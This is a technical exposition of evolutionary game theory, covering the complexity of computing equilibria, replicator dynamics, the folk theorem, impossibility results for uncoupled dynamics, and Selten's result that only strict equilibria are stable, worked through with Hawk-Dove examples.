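### The cost of large games

Biologists and economists usually analyse games with two to five strategies on each side, and any of these methods solves such games immediately. Computer scientists have strong evidence that no method is fast for every large game.

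The evidence concerns a class of problems called PPAD, which Christos Papadimitriou defined in the early 1990s. The typical problem involves a network of one-way links in which each point has at most one link in and one link out. Given a point with a link out and none in, the task is to find another point where a path starts or stops. Such a point must exist, but the network can be exponentially large, and its links are given only through a rule for finding a point's neighbours. Finding an equilibrium belongs to this class because the Lemke-Howson paths form such a network.

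Chen, Deng and Teng (2007), in *Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria*, proved that the problem is also PPAD-complete, meaning that a fast method for finding equilibria of bimatrix games would give a fast method for every problem in the class. *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) explains that the proof turns any network of this kind into a payoff table whose equilibria simulate, gate by gate, the circuits that describe the network. Researchers had first proved PPAD-completeness for four-player games, and many had expected two-player games to be easier because their equations are linear.

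"Fast" here means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the table's size. No one has proved that PPAD problems lack fast methods. Such a proof would also settle whether P equals NP, which was still open in December 2026 according to the Computational Complexity blog post *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026).

An approximate equilibrium is easier to compute only if the approximation is rough. *A Simple Algorithm Breaking the 1/3 Barrier* (Li and Li, 2026) gives a fast algorithm for games whose payoffs all lie between 0 and 1. It always finds a state pair at which nobody can gain more than about 0.31 by switching; the previous record was one third. In the contest between owners and intruders, where owners' payoffs range from −0.5 to 3, an owner at such a pair could still gain about 1.1 by switching, more than a third of what the territory is worth to it.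 If the permitted gain must shrink as an inverse power of the table's size, the problem is again PPAD-complete.

A computer can simulate an evolutionary process step by step, so a process that came close to equilibrium within a moderate number of steps in every bimatrix game would be a fast algorithm for finding approximate equilibria. If PPAD-complete problems are as hard as they seem, no such process exists, and in some large games populations must take extremely long to get close to equilibrium or never do so. This applies only to the worst cases, which may not include the games found in nature.

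Finding an equilibrium that could be asymptotically stable seems no easier than finding any equilibrium. Kontogiannis and colleagues showed that finding one with index +1 is PPADS-complete, where PPADS is a class that contains PPAD and may be larger.

### Splitting the game in two

Tuyls and colleagues' decomposition, which the previous section used to explain the exchange of payoffs, also gives another way to find equilibria. If x̂ and ŷ have the same support, (x̂, ŷ) is an equilibrium of the two-population game if and only if ŷ is an equilibrium of the one-population game with matrix A and x̂ is an equilibrium of the one-population game with matrix B.

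At an equilibrium, every strategy used in x̂ is a best response to ŷ under the payoffs A. If ŷ uses the same strategies as x̂, then every strategy in ŷ is also a best response to ŷ, so ŷ is an equilibrium of the single-population game with payoffs A. The same reasoning applies to x̂ under the payoffs B, and it also proves the converse.

The abstract of Tuyls and colleagues' article leaves out the condition on supports, and without it the claim is false. In the previous section's counterexample, the convention in which owners fight and intruders retreat is an equilibrium, but all-Dove is not an equilibrium under the owners' payoffs. All-Hawk is not an equilibrium under the intruders' payoffs either, since among Hawks a Dove earns 0 and a Hawk −1. Each separate game has only a mixed equilibrium, with three quarters Hawks under A and one half under B. Combining these gives the mixed pair but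 neither pure convention.

The theorem itself states the condition, and the article explains how to get around it. "The same strategy" in two different roles is only a matter of numbering, so one can renumber the strategies of one population. Let strategy 1 be Hawk for owners but Dove for intruders, and let strategy 2 be the opposite. The two matrices become:

| | A: opponent uses 1 | A: opponent uses 2 | B: opponent uses 1 | B: opponent uses 2 |
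|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own strategy 1 | 3 | −0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Own strategy 2 | 1.5 | 0 | −1 | 2 |

In both games, all-1 and all-2 are now equilibria. All-1 is the convention in which owners fight and intruders retreat, and all-2 is the paradoxical one. Each game also has a mixed equilibrium, in which a quarter of the population uses strategy 1 under A and half uses it under B. Combining these two mixtures gives the mixed pair again.

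If the populations have different numbers of strategies, one adds a strategy that always does badly to the smaller set. To be sure of finding every equilibrium of a nondegenerate game, one must check every renumbering of the strategies. With ten strategies in each role, there are 3.6 million renumberings, compared with about 185,000 pairs of equal-sized supports. The decomposition is therefore more useful for drawing pictures than for saving computation. With three strategies in each role, each separate game can be drawn in a flat triangle, whereas showing both populations' states together takes four dimensions.

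Those pictures show where the equilibria are, but not how two populations change over time. In a single population with the owners' payoffs, selection brings the share of Hawks to three quarters and keeps it there. Two separate populations near the mixed pair generally move away from it, as later sections explain. Tuyls and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not decompose the game away from its equilibria.

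### Payoffs estimated from simulations

All these methods need a payoff table. No one can write one down for auctions, markets or card games with long sequences of moves, so researchers estimate one. They choose a few complete strategies, let simulated agents play them against each other many times, and tabulate the average results. *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* (Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald, 2024) traces the method to work from around 2000 on supply chains and on bidding among up to twenty agents with three strategies.

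The results depend on the estimates, and the poker example in Tuyls and colleagues' article shows by how much. The game is Leduc poker, which uses a deck of six cards. A learning algorithm produced three strategies for each player, and the first player's average winnings are:

| First player | Opponent's strategy 1 | Opponent's strategy 2 | Opponent's strategy 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy 1 | −0.16 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
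| Strategy 2 | 0.64 | −0.17 | −0.31 |
| Strategy 3 | 0.79 | 1.06 | −0.37 |

The second player's winnings are the same numbers with the opposite sign. At the equilibrium, the first player's shares are 0.83 for strategy 1 and 0.17 for strategy 3, and the second player's shares for the same strategies are 0.32 and 0.68. The first player's strategies 1 and 3 earn about 0.003 there, and the unused strategy 2 earns about −0.005. If the average 0.64 were 0.67, strategy 2 would earn more than the other two, so the pair would no longer be an equilibrium and the support would change.

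Wellman and colleagues also point out that the table usually covers only a small part of the possible strategies. At an equilibrium of the table, no player can gain by switching to another strategy in it, but a player might still do better with a strategy that the researchers did not simulate.

### Speed and starting point

Multiplying all of one population's payoffs by the same positive number does not change the equilibria, because the best responses stay the same. It can still change which equilibrium the populations reach.

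Suppose that 45 per cent of owners and 70 per cent of intruders are Hawks. By the formulas from the previous section, Hawk then has an advantage of 0.1 in both populations, so Hawks spread in both. If Hawks pass one half among owners first, Hawk becomes the worse strategy for intruders, and the populations evolve to the convention in which owners fight. If Hawks pass three quarters among intruders first, Hawk becomes the worse strategy for owners, and the populations evolve to the paradoxical convention. Under the replicator equation, the owners reach their threshold first if both populations change at the same speed. If the intruders change twice as fast, for example because their generations are half as long, they reach theirs first. Doubling every entry of B instead has the same effect.

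Both cases have the same three equilibria, and choosing between them also requires the starting shares, the relative speeds and the rule by which shares change.

### Where the equations stop being linear

The problem stays linear when members of the same role also meet, but it becomes larger. The payoffs in population 1 are then Ay + Cx, which depend on both states, so one can no longer solve for y and x separately. The two supports can also differ in size, because a population's own state can now equalise the payoffs of its strategies. Suppose each owner also has one meeting with another owner, and each intruder with another intruder, as in the previous section, but two Hawks who meet in this way lose 2 each. If all intruders are Doves, Hawk's advantage for owners is 1.5 − 2x₁, which is zero when three quarters of owners are Hawks. Hawk's advantage for intruders is then 1 − 2 × 0.75 = −0.5,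 so they all remain Doves. Owners use two strategies at this equilibrium and intruders use one. Support enumeration still works, but it has to try every pair of supports.

With three populations, the computation is essentially the same if members meet in pairs, because the payoffs from the different meetings add up. But if one member from each population meets at the same time, a strategy's payoff depends on the probability of each combination of opponents, which is a product of two shares. The equations then contain products of unknowns even after one has guessed the supports.

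In a game between three populations, the equilibrium shares can be irrational even if all the payoffs are whole numbers. For example, let x, y and z be the shares that use strategy 1 in the three populations. Strategy 1 earns 1, except that it earns −1 if all three individuals use it, and strategy 2 always earns 0. The expected payoff of strategy 1 in population 1 is then 1 − 2yz. If all three populations use both strategies at equilibrium, yz, xz and xy must all equal 1/2, so each share is √(1/2), or about 0.707. In a nondegenerate game between two populations that meet in pairs, whole-number payoffs always give rational shares, because the shares solve linear equations.

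Larger groups cause the same difficulty even with only two populations. If each female meets two males at once, her payoff contains the squares of the shares of the males' strategies, and with more males, higher powers. Payoffs that depend on a whole population, such as the delays in Sandholm's road example, can be any function of the shares. For such games, one usually has to approximate an equilibrium, for instance by dividing the space of states into smaller and smaller cells that close in on a fixed point.

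## Selection dynamics and why every equilibrium is a rest point

Following two populations through time takes a rule for how their shares change. The usual rule comes from counting offspring.

### From growth rates to the replicator equations

Let nᵢ be the number of members of population 1 that use strategy i, and suppose that offspring use the same strategy as their parent. These numbers then grow at a rate equal to a baseline g plus the strategy's payoff:

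dnᵢ/dt = nᵢ (g + (Ay)ᵢ).

The population as a whole grows at the average of these rates, which is g + x·Ay. A strategy's share rises if its users multiply faster than the whole population, and the growth rate of the share is the difference between the two rates. The baseline cancels. The same reasoning holds for population 2, and together the two populations follow

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ ((Ay)ᵢ − x·Ay)

dyⱼ/dt = yⱼ ((Bx)ⱼ − y·Bx).

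These are the replicator equations for two populations. Seasons or crowding may change the baseline without affecting the shares, as long as the baseline is the same for every strategy in a population.

In the contest between owners and intruders, with x₁ and y₁ again the shares of Hawks, the equations reduce to

dx₁/dt = x₁(1 − x₁)(1.5 − 2y₁)

dy₁/dt = y₁(1 − y₁)(1 − 2x₁).

The last factor in each line is Hawk's payoff advantage. When 70 per cent of owners and 40 per cent of intruders are Hawks, the owners' share rises at a rate of 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.147 per unit of time and the intruders' share falls at 0.096. The first two factors make change slow when nearly everyone does the same thing. A strategy that nobody uses stays absent because there is no one to reproduce it, while a strategy in use can become ever rarer but never quite disappears.

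The same equations describe populations in which nobody is born or dies. Suppose that each owner occasionally compares itself with another owner picked at random and, if the other's strategy earns more, copies it with a probability proportional to the difference. Owners using strategies i and k compare themselves at a rate proportional to xᵢxₖ, and only the less successful ones switch, so the net flow from k to i is proportional to xᵢxₖ((Ay)ᵢ − (Ay)ₖ). Summing over k gives the replicator equation. Laraki and Mertikopoulos (2012), in *Higher Order Game Dynamics*, derive it another way, from players who keep a running total of what each strategy would have earned and choose strategies with higher totals exponentially more often.

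Real populations are finite and partly subject to chance. Sandholm (2005) explains in *Deterministic Evolutionary Dynamics* that a large enough population stays close to the path given by the equations over any fixed stretch of time, with probability near one. Over unlimited time it does not, because rare chance events eventually push it away. The replicator equation has nonetheless remained the most widely used equation in the field for half a century (Tarnita and Traulsen, 2025, *Reconciling ecology and evolutionary game theory or "When not to think cooperation"*).

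### Payoffs that selection ignores

Suppose every owner got an extra 10 from meeting a Dove, whatever the owner did. The Dove column of matrix A would change from 3 and 1.5 to 13 and 11.5. Each owner strategy would earn 10y₂ more, and so would the average owner, so the differences in the replicator equation would stay the same. The equilibria would not change either, since the equilibrium condition compares strategies against the same opponents. Owners would be much better off, but this would not make Doves more common among the intruders, whose payoffs would be the same as before.

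In general, one can add any constant to a column of A or B without affecting the motion or the equilibria. Subtracting 1.5 from the Dove column of A leaves

| Owner plays | Intruder plays Hawk | Intruder plays Dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| Dove | 0 | 0 |

so for selection among owners only two numbers matter: what an owner gains by fighting a Hawk and what it gains by fighting a Dove. For intruders these numbers are −1 and 1. Adding a constant to a row is different, because it favours one strategy over the others. If Dove owners earned 1 more against every opponent, Hawk's advantage would shrink to 0.5 − 2y₁, and the mixed equilibrium would have 25 per cent Hawks among the intruders instead of 75.

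### Rest points that are not equilibria

A state pair is a rest point if no strategy's share is changing. Under the replicator equations, this means each strategy is either absent or earns its population's average payoff, so all strategies in use in a population earn the same. Every Nash equilibrium meets this condition and also requires that no absent strategy earn more than those in use.

The contest has five rest points. Four are the pairs in which each population uses a single strategy, since there is then nothing to select from, and the fifth is the mixed pair. If all owners and all intruders are Hawks, for example, both sides do badly and any Dove would do better, but the populations stay as they are because there are no Doves to spread.

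A rest point (x̂, ŷ) is a Nash equilibrium exactly when no absent strategy in either population would have a positive growth rate if a few individuals began to use it. In population 1, the growth rate of an absent strategy i would be (Aŷ)ᵢ − x̂·Aŷ.

| Hawks among owners | Hawks among intruders | Growth rate of the absent owner strategy | Growth rate of the absent intruder strategy | Equilibrium? |
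|---|---|---|---|---|
| all | all | Dove, 0.5 | Dove, 1 | no |
| none | none | Hawk, 1.5 | Hawk, 1 | no |
| all | none | Dove, −1.5 | Hawk, −1 | yes |
| none | all | Hawk, −0.5 | Dove, −1 | yes |
| 1/2 | 3/4 | none absent | none absent | yes |

If one intruder in a thousand became a Dove in the all-Hawk pair, the Doves' share would at first multiply by about 2.7 in each unit of time. Hofbauer and Sigmund note that these growth rates are eigenvalues of the replicator equation linearised at the rest point, in the directions that introduce an absent strategy. So the static test for an equilibrium is also a partial test of stability, which covers the arrival of new strategies but not shifts in the shares of existing ones.

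### The folk theorem

The folk theorem of evolutionary game theory consists of the main results that connect equilibria with dynamics. Hofbauer and Sigmund state it for one population, and the proofs are just as short for two. The theorem uses two notions of stability. A rest point is Lyapunov stable if paths that start close to it stay close. It is asymptotically stable if, in addition, all paths that start close enough converge to it.

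**Every Nash equilibrium is a rest point.** By the support rule, all strategies in use within a population at equilibrium earn the same payoff. That payoff is therefore the population's average, so their shares do not change. Absent strategies stay absent. The converse is false, since the state in which everyone is a Hawk, for example, is a rest point but not an equilibrium.

**Every strict equilibrium is asymptotically stable.** A strict equilibrium is pure, so each population uses one strategy, and every alternative earns less. Payoffs vary continuously with the shares, so those two strategies remain best, by at least some fixed margin, at all state pairs where nearly everyone uses them. From any such pair both majorities grow, so the path stays in the neighbourhood and the minorities shrink exponentially towards zero. In the contest, the populations evolve to the convention in which owners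 fight and intruders retreat whenever more than half of the owners and fewer than three quarters of the intruders are Hawks.

An asymptotically stable rest point need not be strict if members of the same role also meet. In the earlier example where two Hawks who meet within a role lose 2 each, one equilibrium has three quarters of owners and no intruders playing Hawk. A few Hawk intruders would die out at a rate of about 0.5. Hawk becomes the worse strategy for owners if more of them play it, and the better one if fewer do. The equilibrium therefore attracts all nearby paths, although the owners use two strategies. When payoffs arise only between the roles, only strict equilibria are asymptotically stable, as *The Stabilisation of Equilibria in Evolutionary Game Dynamics through Mutation* (2019) notes and the next section explains.

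**Every Lyapunov stable rest point is a Nash equilibrium.** If a rest point is not an equilibrium, some absent strategy earns more than its population's average there, and by continuity it beats that average by at least some margin d > 0 at all nearby state pairs. If this strategy is introduced at a tiny share, the share grows at least as fast as e^(dt) while the path stays nearby. Since a share cannot exceed 1, the path must leave the neighbourhood, however small the initial share was, so the rest point is not Lyapunov stable.

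The mixed equilibrium of the contest shows that an equilibrium need not be stable. If the Hawk shares are 51 per cent among owners and 74 per cent among intruders, instead of the equilibrium shares of 50 and 75, Hawk has an advantage of 0.02 for owners and a disadvantage of 0.02 for intruders, so both populations move further from the equilibrium.

**If all strategies are present at the start and the path converges, its limit is a Nash equilibrium.** The limit must be a rest point, since otherwise the path would keep moving through it. If some strategy earned more than the average at the limit, its growth rate would eventually stay above some positive number, and its share would grow past 1, which is impossible. The result requires all strategies to be present at the start, because a population without Hawks can stay all-Dove forever.

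Some equilibria are not the limit of any such path. In Nash's small example, where both sides earn 1 if both choose their first strategy and 0 otherwise, let x₁ and y₁ be the shares that use the first strategy. The equations are

dx₁/dt = x₁(1 − x₁)y₁ and dy₁/dt = y₁(1 − y₁)x₁,

so both shares always rise when both are present, and no path approaches the equilibrium in which everyone uses the second strategy. The escape is slow at first, because the absent strategy has a growth rate of exactly zero at that equilibrium. If 1 per cent of each population uses the first strategy, it takes about 103 units of time for the share to reach one half, and then about 6 more to reach 99 per cent.

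The folk theorem restricts where paths can settle but does not guarantee that they settle. In the game where one population gains by matching and the other by differing, paths circle the equilibrium without approaching it, as a later section shows.

### Other rules of growth and imitation

The proofs use little of the replicator equation's exact form. They require only that growth rates vary continuously with the state pair, that they average to zero in each population, and that a strategy grows faster than another in the same population exactly when it earns more. Such rules are called payoff-monotone. If all strategies in use earn the same, they grow at the same rate, which must be zero because the average is zero. An absent strategy that earns more than those in use then has a positive growth rate. The other steps also carry over, and Hofbauer and Sigmund confirm that the whole theorem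 holds for these rules.

The conclusions still hold if individuals copy others with a probability that rises nonlinearly with payoff. The speed and shape of the paths can change, as can the borders between the sets of starting points that lead to different equilibria. The stability of mixed equilibria can also change. John Maynard Smith's version of the equation, which divides each growth rate by the population's average payoff, is payoff-monotone, but under it some mixed equilibria attract nearby paths, as a later section explains.

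Payoff-monotone rules also eliminate any strategy that earns less than some other strategy against every opponent. If strategy k always earns less than strategy i, then k's share shrinks relative to i's by at least a fixed proportional rate, so it tends to zero. Under the replicator equation, the ratio xₖ/xᵢ changes at a proportional rate equal to the payoff difference (Ay)ₖ − (Ay)ᵢ.

Imitation can only spread strategies that someone already uses. If individuals instead work out which strategies would earn more and try them even when nobody uses them, an all-Hawk pair is no longer a rest point. The rule from Nash's existence proof, turned into a differential equation, works this way. Sandholm gives a general reason why equilibria are rest points under such rules. Under most of them, whenever a population moves, the strategies that gain shares earn more, on balance, than those that lose them.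 At an equilibrium the strategies in use already earn the most, so no such move is possible and the population stays where it is.

However, rules that let individuals try new strategies can also let strictly dominated ones survive. Sandholm reports a proof that, under any continuous rule of this kind that also lets unused best responses grow, this happens in some games. Individuals switch to whatever is doing reasonably well at the moment, even if it is never the best strategy.

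### When scores are logarithms of shares

The folk theorem fails if the growth rate follows something other than the expected payoff. Ruiz-Serra, Ay and Harré (2026), in *Bayesian Replicator Dynamics and the Inversion of Strict Dominance in Bimatrix Games*, kept the replicator equation but replaced the payoff (Ay)ᵢ with

aᵢ₁ ln y₁ + aᵢ₂ ln y₂ + …

The model describes a single agent planning its move. The state x is the agent's confidence in each of its own strategies, and y is its forecast of what the opponent will do. The agent treats each row of the payoff matrix as a list of how often to expect each opposing action, and gives more weight to rows that fit its forecast better. The formula is the logarithm of that fit, up to a term that the model omits.

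Every share is less than 1, so its logarithm is negative and a larger payoff lowers the score. A strategy i that earns more than strategy k against every opponent therefore always has a lower score than k. When the payoff gap is at least δ and the opponent has two strategies, the scores differ by at least 1.39δ, so the ratio xᵢ/xₖ falls exponentially and the model eliminates the strictly dominant strategy.

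In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, two cooperators earn 3 each, two defectors earn 1 each, and a defector who meets a cooperator earns 5 while the cooperator earns 0. Defection is therefore strictly dominant. Against an opponent equally likely to cooperate or defect, cooperation scores 3 ln 0.5, or −2.08, and defection scores 6 ln 0.5, or −4.16. Cooperation always scores at least 1.91 higher than defection, so every path on which both strategies are present leads to mutual cooperation, which is not a Nash equilibrium. In the Harmony game, where cooperation is dominant, the same mechanism leads to mutual defection.

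If neither side has a dominant strategy, the overall pattern stays the same but the mixed rest point moves. In the contest between owners and intruders, the two conventions still attract, but owners get equal scores from Hawk and Dove when y₁ = (1 − y₁)³, so the share of Hawk intruders at the mixed rest point is 32 per cent instead of 75.

The reversal is mathematically exact, but it has little bearing on animals, because when individuals meet at random in pairs, their average number of offspring is a weighted sum of payoffs, not of logarithms. Even for learners, whether the reversal holds depends on the omitted term, a combinatorial factor in the probability of a list of counts. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues calculate that in the Prisoner's Dilemma this factor would favour defection by 1.79, which is not quite enough to undo the reversal. Adding 20 to every payoff changes nothing in the model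 without the factor, but it raises the factor's advantage to defection to 1.98, and defection then increases at some state pairs.

### Why no rule reaches equilibrium in every game

The replicator equation does not always lead to an equilibrium, and several theorems show that no rule satisfying fairly mild conditions always does. Each theorem assumes less about how individuals behave than the one before.

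Hofbauer and Sigmund report a result by Josef Hofbauer and Jeroen Swinkels on rules under which a population always moves towards a better reply to the current state. Hofbauer and Swinkels constructed a family of games, each with a single equilibrium that uses all strategies. For every rule of this kind that varies continuously with the payoffs, some games in the family have a whole region of starting points from which the population does not converge to the equilibrium.

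Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, dropped the assumption that individuals move towards better replies. They required only that the rule for how populations change be uncoupled, meaning that the change in one population may depend on the current state of both populations and on its own payoffs, but not on the other population's payoffs. Natural selection is uncoupled because intruders' payoffs affect which owners reproduce only through how the intruders behave.

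For example, in the game where population 1 wants to match and population 2 wants to differ, both populations split evenly at the only equilibrium. If population 2 earns 1.1 instead of 1 for choosing option 2 against option 1, it still splits evenly at the new equilibrium, but the share of population 1 using option 1 falls to 1/2.1, or about 47.6 per cent. A rule that finds the equilibrium in both games must keep population 1 still at these shares in the new game. An uncoupled rule moves population 1 using only that population's own payoffs, which are the same in both games, so it must also keep population 1 still at these shares in the original game.

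The same is true for any other small change in that payoff. So in the original game, if population 1 is slightly off balance while population 2 is evenly split, population 1 does not move back toward balance. By the same argument, neither does population 2 when population 1 is evenly split. For all small disturbances to die out exponentially, the rates at which each population's imbalance grows when the other is evenly split must add up to a negative number, and here they add up to zero.

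Hart and Mas-Colell's example with finitely many strategies has three populations, but they note that the argument applies to other equilibria at which all strategies are in use, given a suitable family of nearby games. Besides uncoupledness, they assume that the dynamics involve no chance or memory, that the equations are smooth, and that disturbances near the equilibrium die out exponentially. The smoothness assumption matters. If individuals switch at a steady rate to whatever strategy is currently best, the dynamics are uncoupled but change direction abruptly, and according to Hofbauer and Sigmund they reach equilibrium whenever one of the two populations has only two strategies. With three or more strategies in each population, they can cycle.

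*An impossibility theorem in game dynamics* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2023) proves that in some games no continuous rule without chance can meet two conditions, even if it uses everyone's payoffs. The first is that every Nash equilibrium is a rest point. The second is that some quantity falls along every path until the path reaches an equilibrium, and is constant on each connected set of equilibria. In these games, even a rule that computes an equilibrium and moves straight towards it cannot meet both conditions.

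The proof uses a game with three strategies on each side, whose equilibria form a closed loop in the four-dimensional space of state pairs. If the loop were stable and attracted every state pair, the flow would continuously shrink the whole space into a thin band around the loop. This band has a hole through it, but the space of state pairs has none, and no continuous flow can create a hole by shrinking the space into itself.

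The conditions require more than that every path end at an equilibrium. Milionis and colleagues discuss a rule for this same game that achieves this but fails the conditions, because some of these equilibria lie at the start of other paths, and small repeated disturbances could push the populations along the loop and across it repeatedly. The game is also degenerate. For nondegenerate games, they construct a rule that meets both conditions by choosing one equilibrium in advance and moving towards it. No known method finds that equilibrium quickly in every large game, and selection has no mechanism for picking it out. If every approximate equilibrium must also be a rest point, the impossibility extends to a non-negligible set of games.

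These theorems do not cover rules that involve chance. A rule that jumps to random state pairs eventually lands close to an equilibrium, but the time this takes grows exponentially with the size of the game. Players who experiment at random and have some memory can search more efficiently. Hart and Mas-Colell, in *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, showed that in any game with a pure equilibrium, uncoupled players who remember only the last two rounds can reach such an equilibrium with probability one.

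## Why only strict equilibria attract when payoffs arise only between the roles

The folk theorem establishes that every strict equilibrium attracts nearby paths, but not whether non-strict equilibria can. In a bimatrix game, where individuals earn payoffs only from members of the other role, they cannot. Selten proved this by comparing the payoffs of residents and mutants. Another proof follows a patch of starting points through time and shows that it cannot shrink to a mixed pair.

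Both proofs rely on the fact that an individual's payoff depends on the behaviour of the other role but not on that of its own role. If Hawks become slightly too common among owners, an owner's payoff from fighting stays the same. Only the intruders' payoffs change, so nothing directly brings the share of Hawks among owners back down.

### A game for individuals who take both roles

An evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS) must resist invasion by mutants from its own population, so Selten first had to turn a game with two roles into a game within one population. In this symmetrised game, chance gives one of the two opponents role 1 and the other role 2. A strategy is a plan (x, y), which means "use x in role 1 and y in role 2". If both roles are equally likely, the plan (x, y) earns on average

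½ x·Aŷ + ½ y·Bx̂

against an opponent with the plan (x̂, ŷ). The two halves of this sum are independent, because x appears only in one and y only in the other. No plan does better than (x̂, ŷ) against (x̂, ŷ) exactly when x̂ is a best response to ŷ and ŷ is a best response to x̂. The plans that are best responses to themselves are therefore the Nash equilibria of the original game.

To be an ESS, a plan must meet two conditions:

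1. No mutant earns more against the residents than the residents earn against each other.
2. If a mutant earns exactly as much against the residents, then the residents earn more against that mutant than the mutants earn against each other.

The second condition is what makes mixtures stable in a population without roles. In the contest with a resource worth 2 and an injury worth −4, the equilibrium is to fight half the time. A mutant that always fights earns 0.5 against a resident, the same as another resident would. But a mutant earns −1 against another mutant, while a resident earns −0.5 against a mutant, so the mutants do worse once they start to meet each other.

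### Selten's proof

Suppose that (x̂, ŷ) is an equilibrium but not a strict one. Then at least one role, say role 2, has another best response y′, which earns as much against x̂ as ŷ does. A mutant with the plan (x̂, y′) differs from the residents only in role 2.

In role 1, the mutant behaves like a resident and earns the same against any opponent. In role 2, it meets only opponents in role 1, and they all use x̂, whether resident or mutant. Against x̂, the mutant's y′ earns as much as the residents' ŷ. The mutant therefore ties with the residents against every opponent, including other mutants, so the second condition fails and the plan is not an ESS.

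Conversely, if (x̂, ŷ) is strict, any mutant earns less in each role where it behaves differently, so it does worse against the residents. The ESSs of the symmetrised game are therefore exactly the strict equilibria. Strict equilibria are pure, so a mixed plan is never an ESS.

In the contest with values of 3 and 2 and a cost of 4, the mixed plan is to fight half the time as an owner and three quarters of the time as an intruder. A mutant that always fights as an owner earns 0.375 in that role, the same as a resident. Intruders average −0.75 against it instead of 0.5, but mutant and resident intruders lose equally. Because of this, selection does not remove the mutants, and their number can drift upwards by chance. Once more than half of owners play Hawk, intruders do better as Doves, and the population moves away from the mixture.

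Selten's theorem also covers games with more than two roles and with incomplete information about the opponent's role. It requires an asymmetry of information, which holds whenever two opponents always have different roles. For example, animals of different ages may compete, each knowing its own age class but not its rival's. The proof still works if rivals never belong to the same class, because a mutant that behaves differently in one class never meets a rival from its own class. If rivals sometimes do belong to the same class, mutants can meet each other in the role where they differ from the rest of the population, and mixtures may be stable.

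The opponents must also be able to recognise which role each of them has, which can even be costly according to *Evolution and the Theory of Games*. In a Hawk-Dove game with a value of 2 and a fighting cost of 4, members of a population who always identify their roles and fight in only one of them earn 1 minus the cost of identification. Pure Hawks and Doves, who ignore the roles, earn 0.5 against them, so the population resists their invasion as long as identification costs less than 0.5.

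Where roles have no effect on payoffs, they work like a signal for one animal to fight and the other to retreat. If the other animal follows the signal, the one meant to fight gets 2 by fighting and 1 by retreating, and the one meant to retreat gets 0 by retreating and −1 by fighting, so each does best to follow the signal too. Robert Aumann called such an arrangement a correlated equilibrium. *Strict and Symmetric Correlated Equilibria Are the Distributions of the ESS's* reports that the patterns of behaviour that ESSs produce in these contests are exactly the strict and symmetric correlated equilibria of the game without roles.

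Two other definitions of stability for several populations also reduce to strict equilibrium, for any number of players. Tu and Juang (2018) note this in *Evolution of Preferences in Multiple Populations* for Taylor's criterion, which adds up payoffs across populations, and for a seemingly weaker one by Ross Cressman.

### The calculation with two strategies

Selten's proof considers one mutant plan at a time, while the dynamic proof deals with all small disturbances together. Hofbauer (1996), in *Evolutionary dynamics for bimatrix games*, credits the central idea of the dynamic proof to Ethan Akin and traces it to a remark in Eshel and Akin (1983), *Coevolutionary Instability of Mixed Nash Solutions*.

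With two strategies in each role, write F(y₁) for the payoff advantage of strategy 1 in population 1, and G(x₁) for its advantage in population 2. The replicator equations are

dx₁/dt = x₁(1 − x₁) F(y₁)

dy₁/dt = y₁(1 − y₁) G(x₁).

Now divide both rates by x₁(1 − x₁)y₁(1 − y₁). This number is positive whenever all strategies are present. Dividing both rates by the same positive number changes how fast the populations move along a path but not the path itself. With s for the new time, the equations become

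dx₁/ds = F(y₁) / (y₁(1 − y₁))

dy₁/ds = G(x₁) / (x₁(1 − x₁)).

Neither x₁ nor y₁ affects its own rate of change any longer. In the contest between owners and intruders, F(y₁) is 1.5 − 2y₁, so when half of the intruders are Hawks, the owners' Hawk share rises at a rate of 0.5/0.25 = 2, whether that share is 10 or 60 per cent.

Picture a small patch of starting points in the square of state pairs. Points at the same height have the same y₁, so they move sideways at the same speed, and the distance between them doesn't change. Points with the same x₁ likewise move up or down at the same speed. The motion can bend and shear the patch, but it cannot change its area. In calculus terms, the patch's area changes at a rate given by the divergence,

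∂(dx₁/ds)/∂x₁ + ∂(dy₁/ds)/∂y₁ = 0 + 0.

If a mixed pair attracted all paths that start in a small disc around it, these paths would eventually all enter a disc with half the area and stay there. The points of the first disc would then fill at most half their original area, which is impossible. So a mixed pair that uses both strategies in both populations cannot be asymptotically stable.

### More strategies, and pairs that leave some out

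Hofbauer found a change of variables that makes the proof equally short for any number of strategies. Instead of the shares, use the logarithms of their ratios to the share of the last strategy:

uᵢ = ln(xᵢ/xₙ) and vⱼ = ln(yⱼ/yₘ).

Under the replicator equation, each logarithm changes at a rate equal to a difference in payoffs:

duᵢ/dt = (Ay)ᵢ − (Ay)ₙ and dvⱼ/dt = (Bx)ⱼ − (Bx)ₘ.

The first rate depends only on y, and so only on the v's, while the second depends only on the u's. Every term of the divergence is zero, so the motion preserves volume in these coordinates, with no need to rescale the speed. Therefore no pair that uses all strategies can be asymptotically stable.

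This argument does not rule out strict equilibria as attractors, because they lie at corners of the space of state pairs, which are infinitely far away in the new coordinates. When the share of one of two strategies rises from 90 to 99 to 99.9 per cent, the logarithm of the ratio of the two shares rises from 2.2 to 4.6 to 6.9, and it has no upper limit. A set of states whose paths all approach a corner therefore keeps its volume in the new coordinates while it shrinks to a point in the original shares.

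The remaining cases are equilibria that leave some strategies unused.

If both populations in the pair are mixed, nearby paths that start without the unused strategies never gain them, so the populations play a smaller game with only the strategies in use. The pair uses every strategy in that smaller game, so it does not attract even these paths.

If only one population is mixed, the strategies it uses all earn the same against the single strategy that the other population uses. Any other mixture of them, paired with that strategy, is also a rest point, so the pair lies on a line or a larger flat piece of rest points. Populations that start at a nearby rest point stay there instead of moving to the pair.

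If each population uses a single strategy but the equilibrium is not strict, some unused strategy earns as much as the one in use. Mixing in a few of its users gives another rest point nearby. If an injury in the contest lowered the payoff by 2 instead of 4 and all owners were Hawks, an intruder would earn 0 whether it fought or retreated. Every mixture of intruders would then be a rest point, and none would attract the others.

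Non-strict equilibria are therefore never asymptotically stable. The folk theorem already rules out rest points that are not equilibria, so a rest point of the replicator equations is asymptotically stable exactly when it is a strict equilibrium.

Hofbauer and Sigmund credit Klaus Ritzberger and Jörgen Weibull with extending the result to more than two populations. The same argument works because a strategy's payoff still depends only on the states of the other populations, even when it includes products of their shares. The rates at which a population's logarithms change therefore do not depend on those logarithms.

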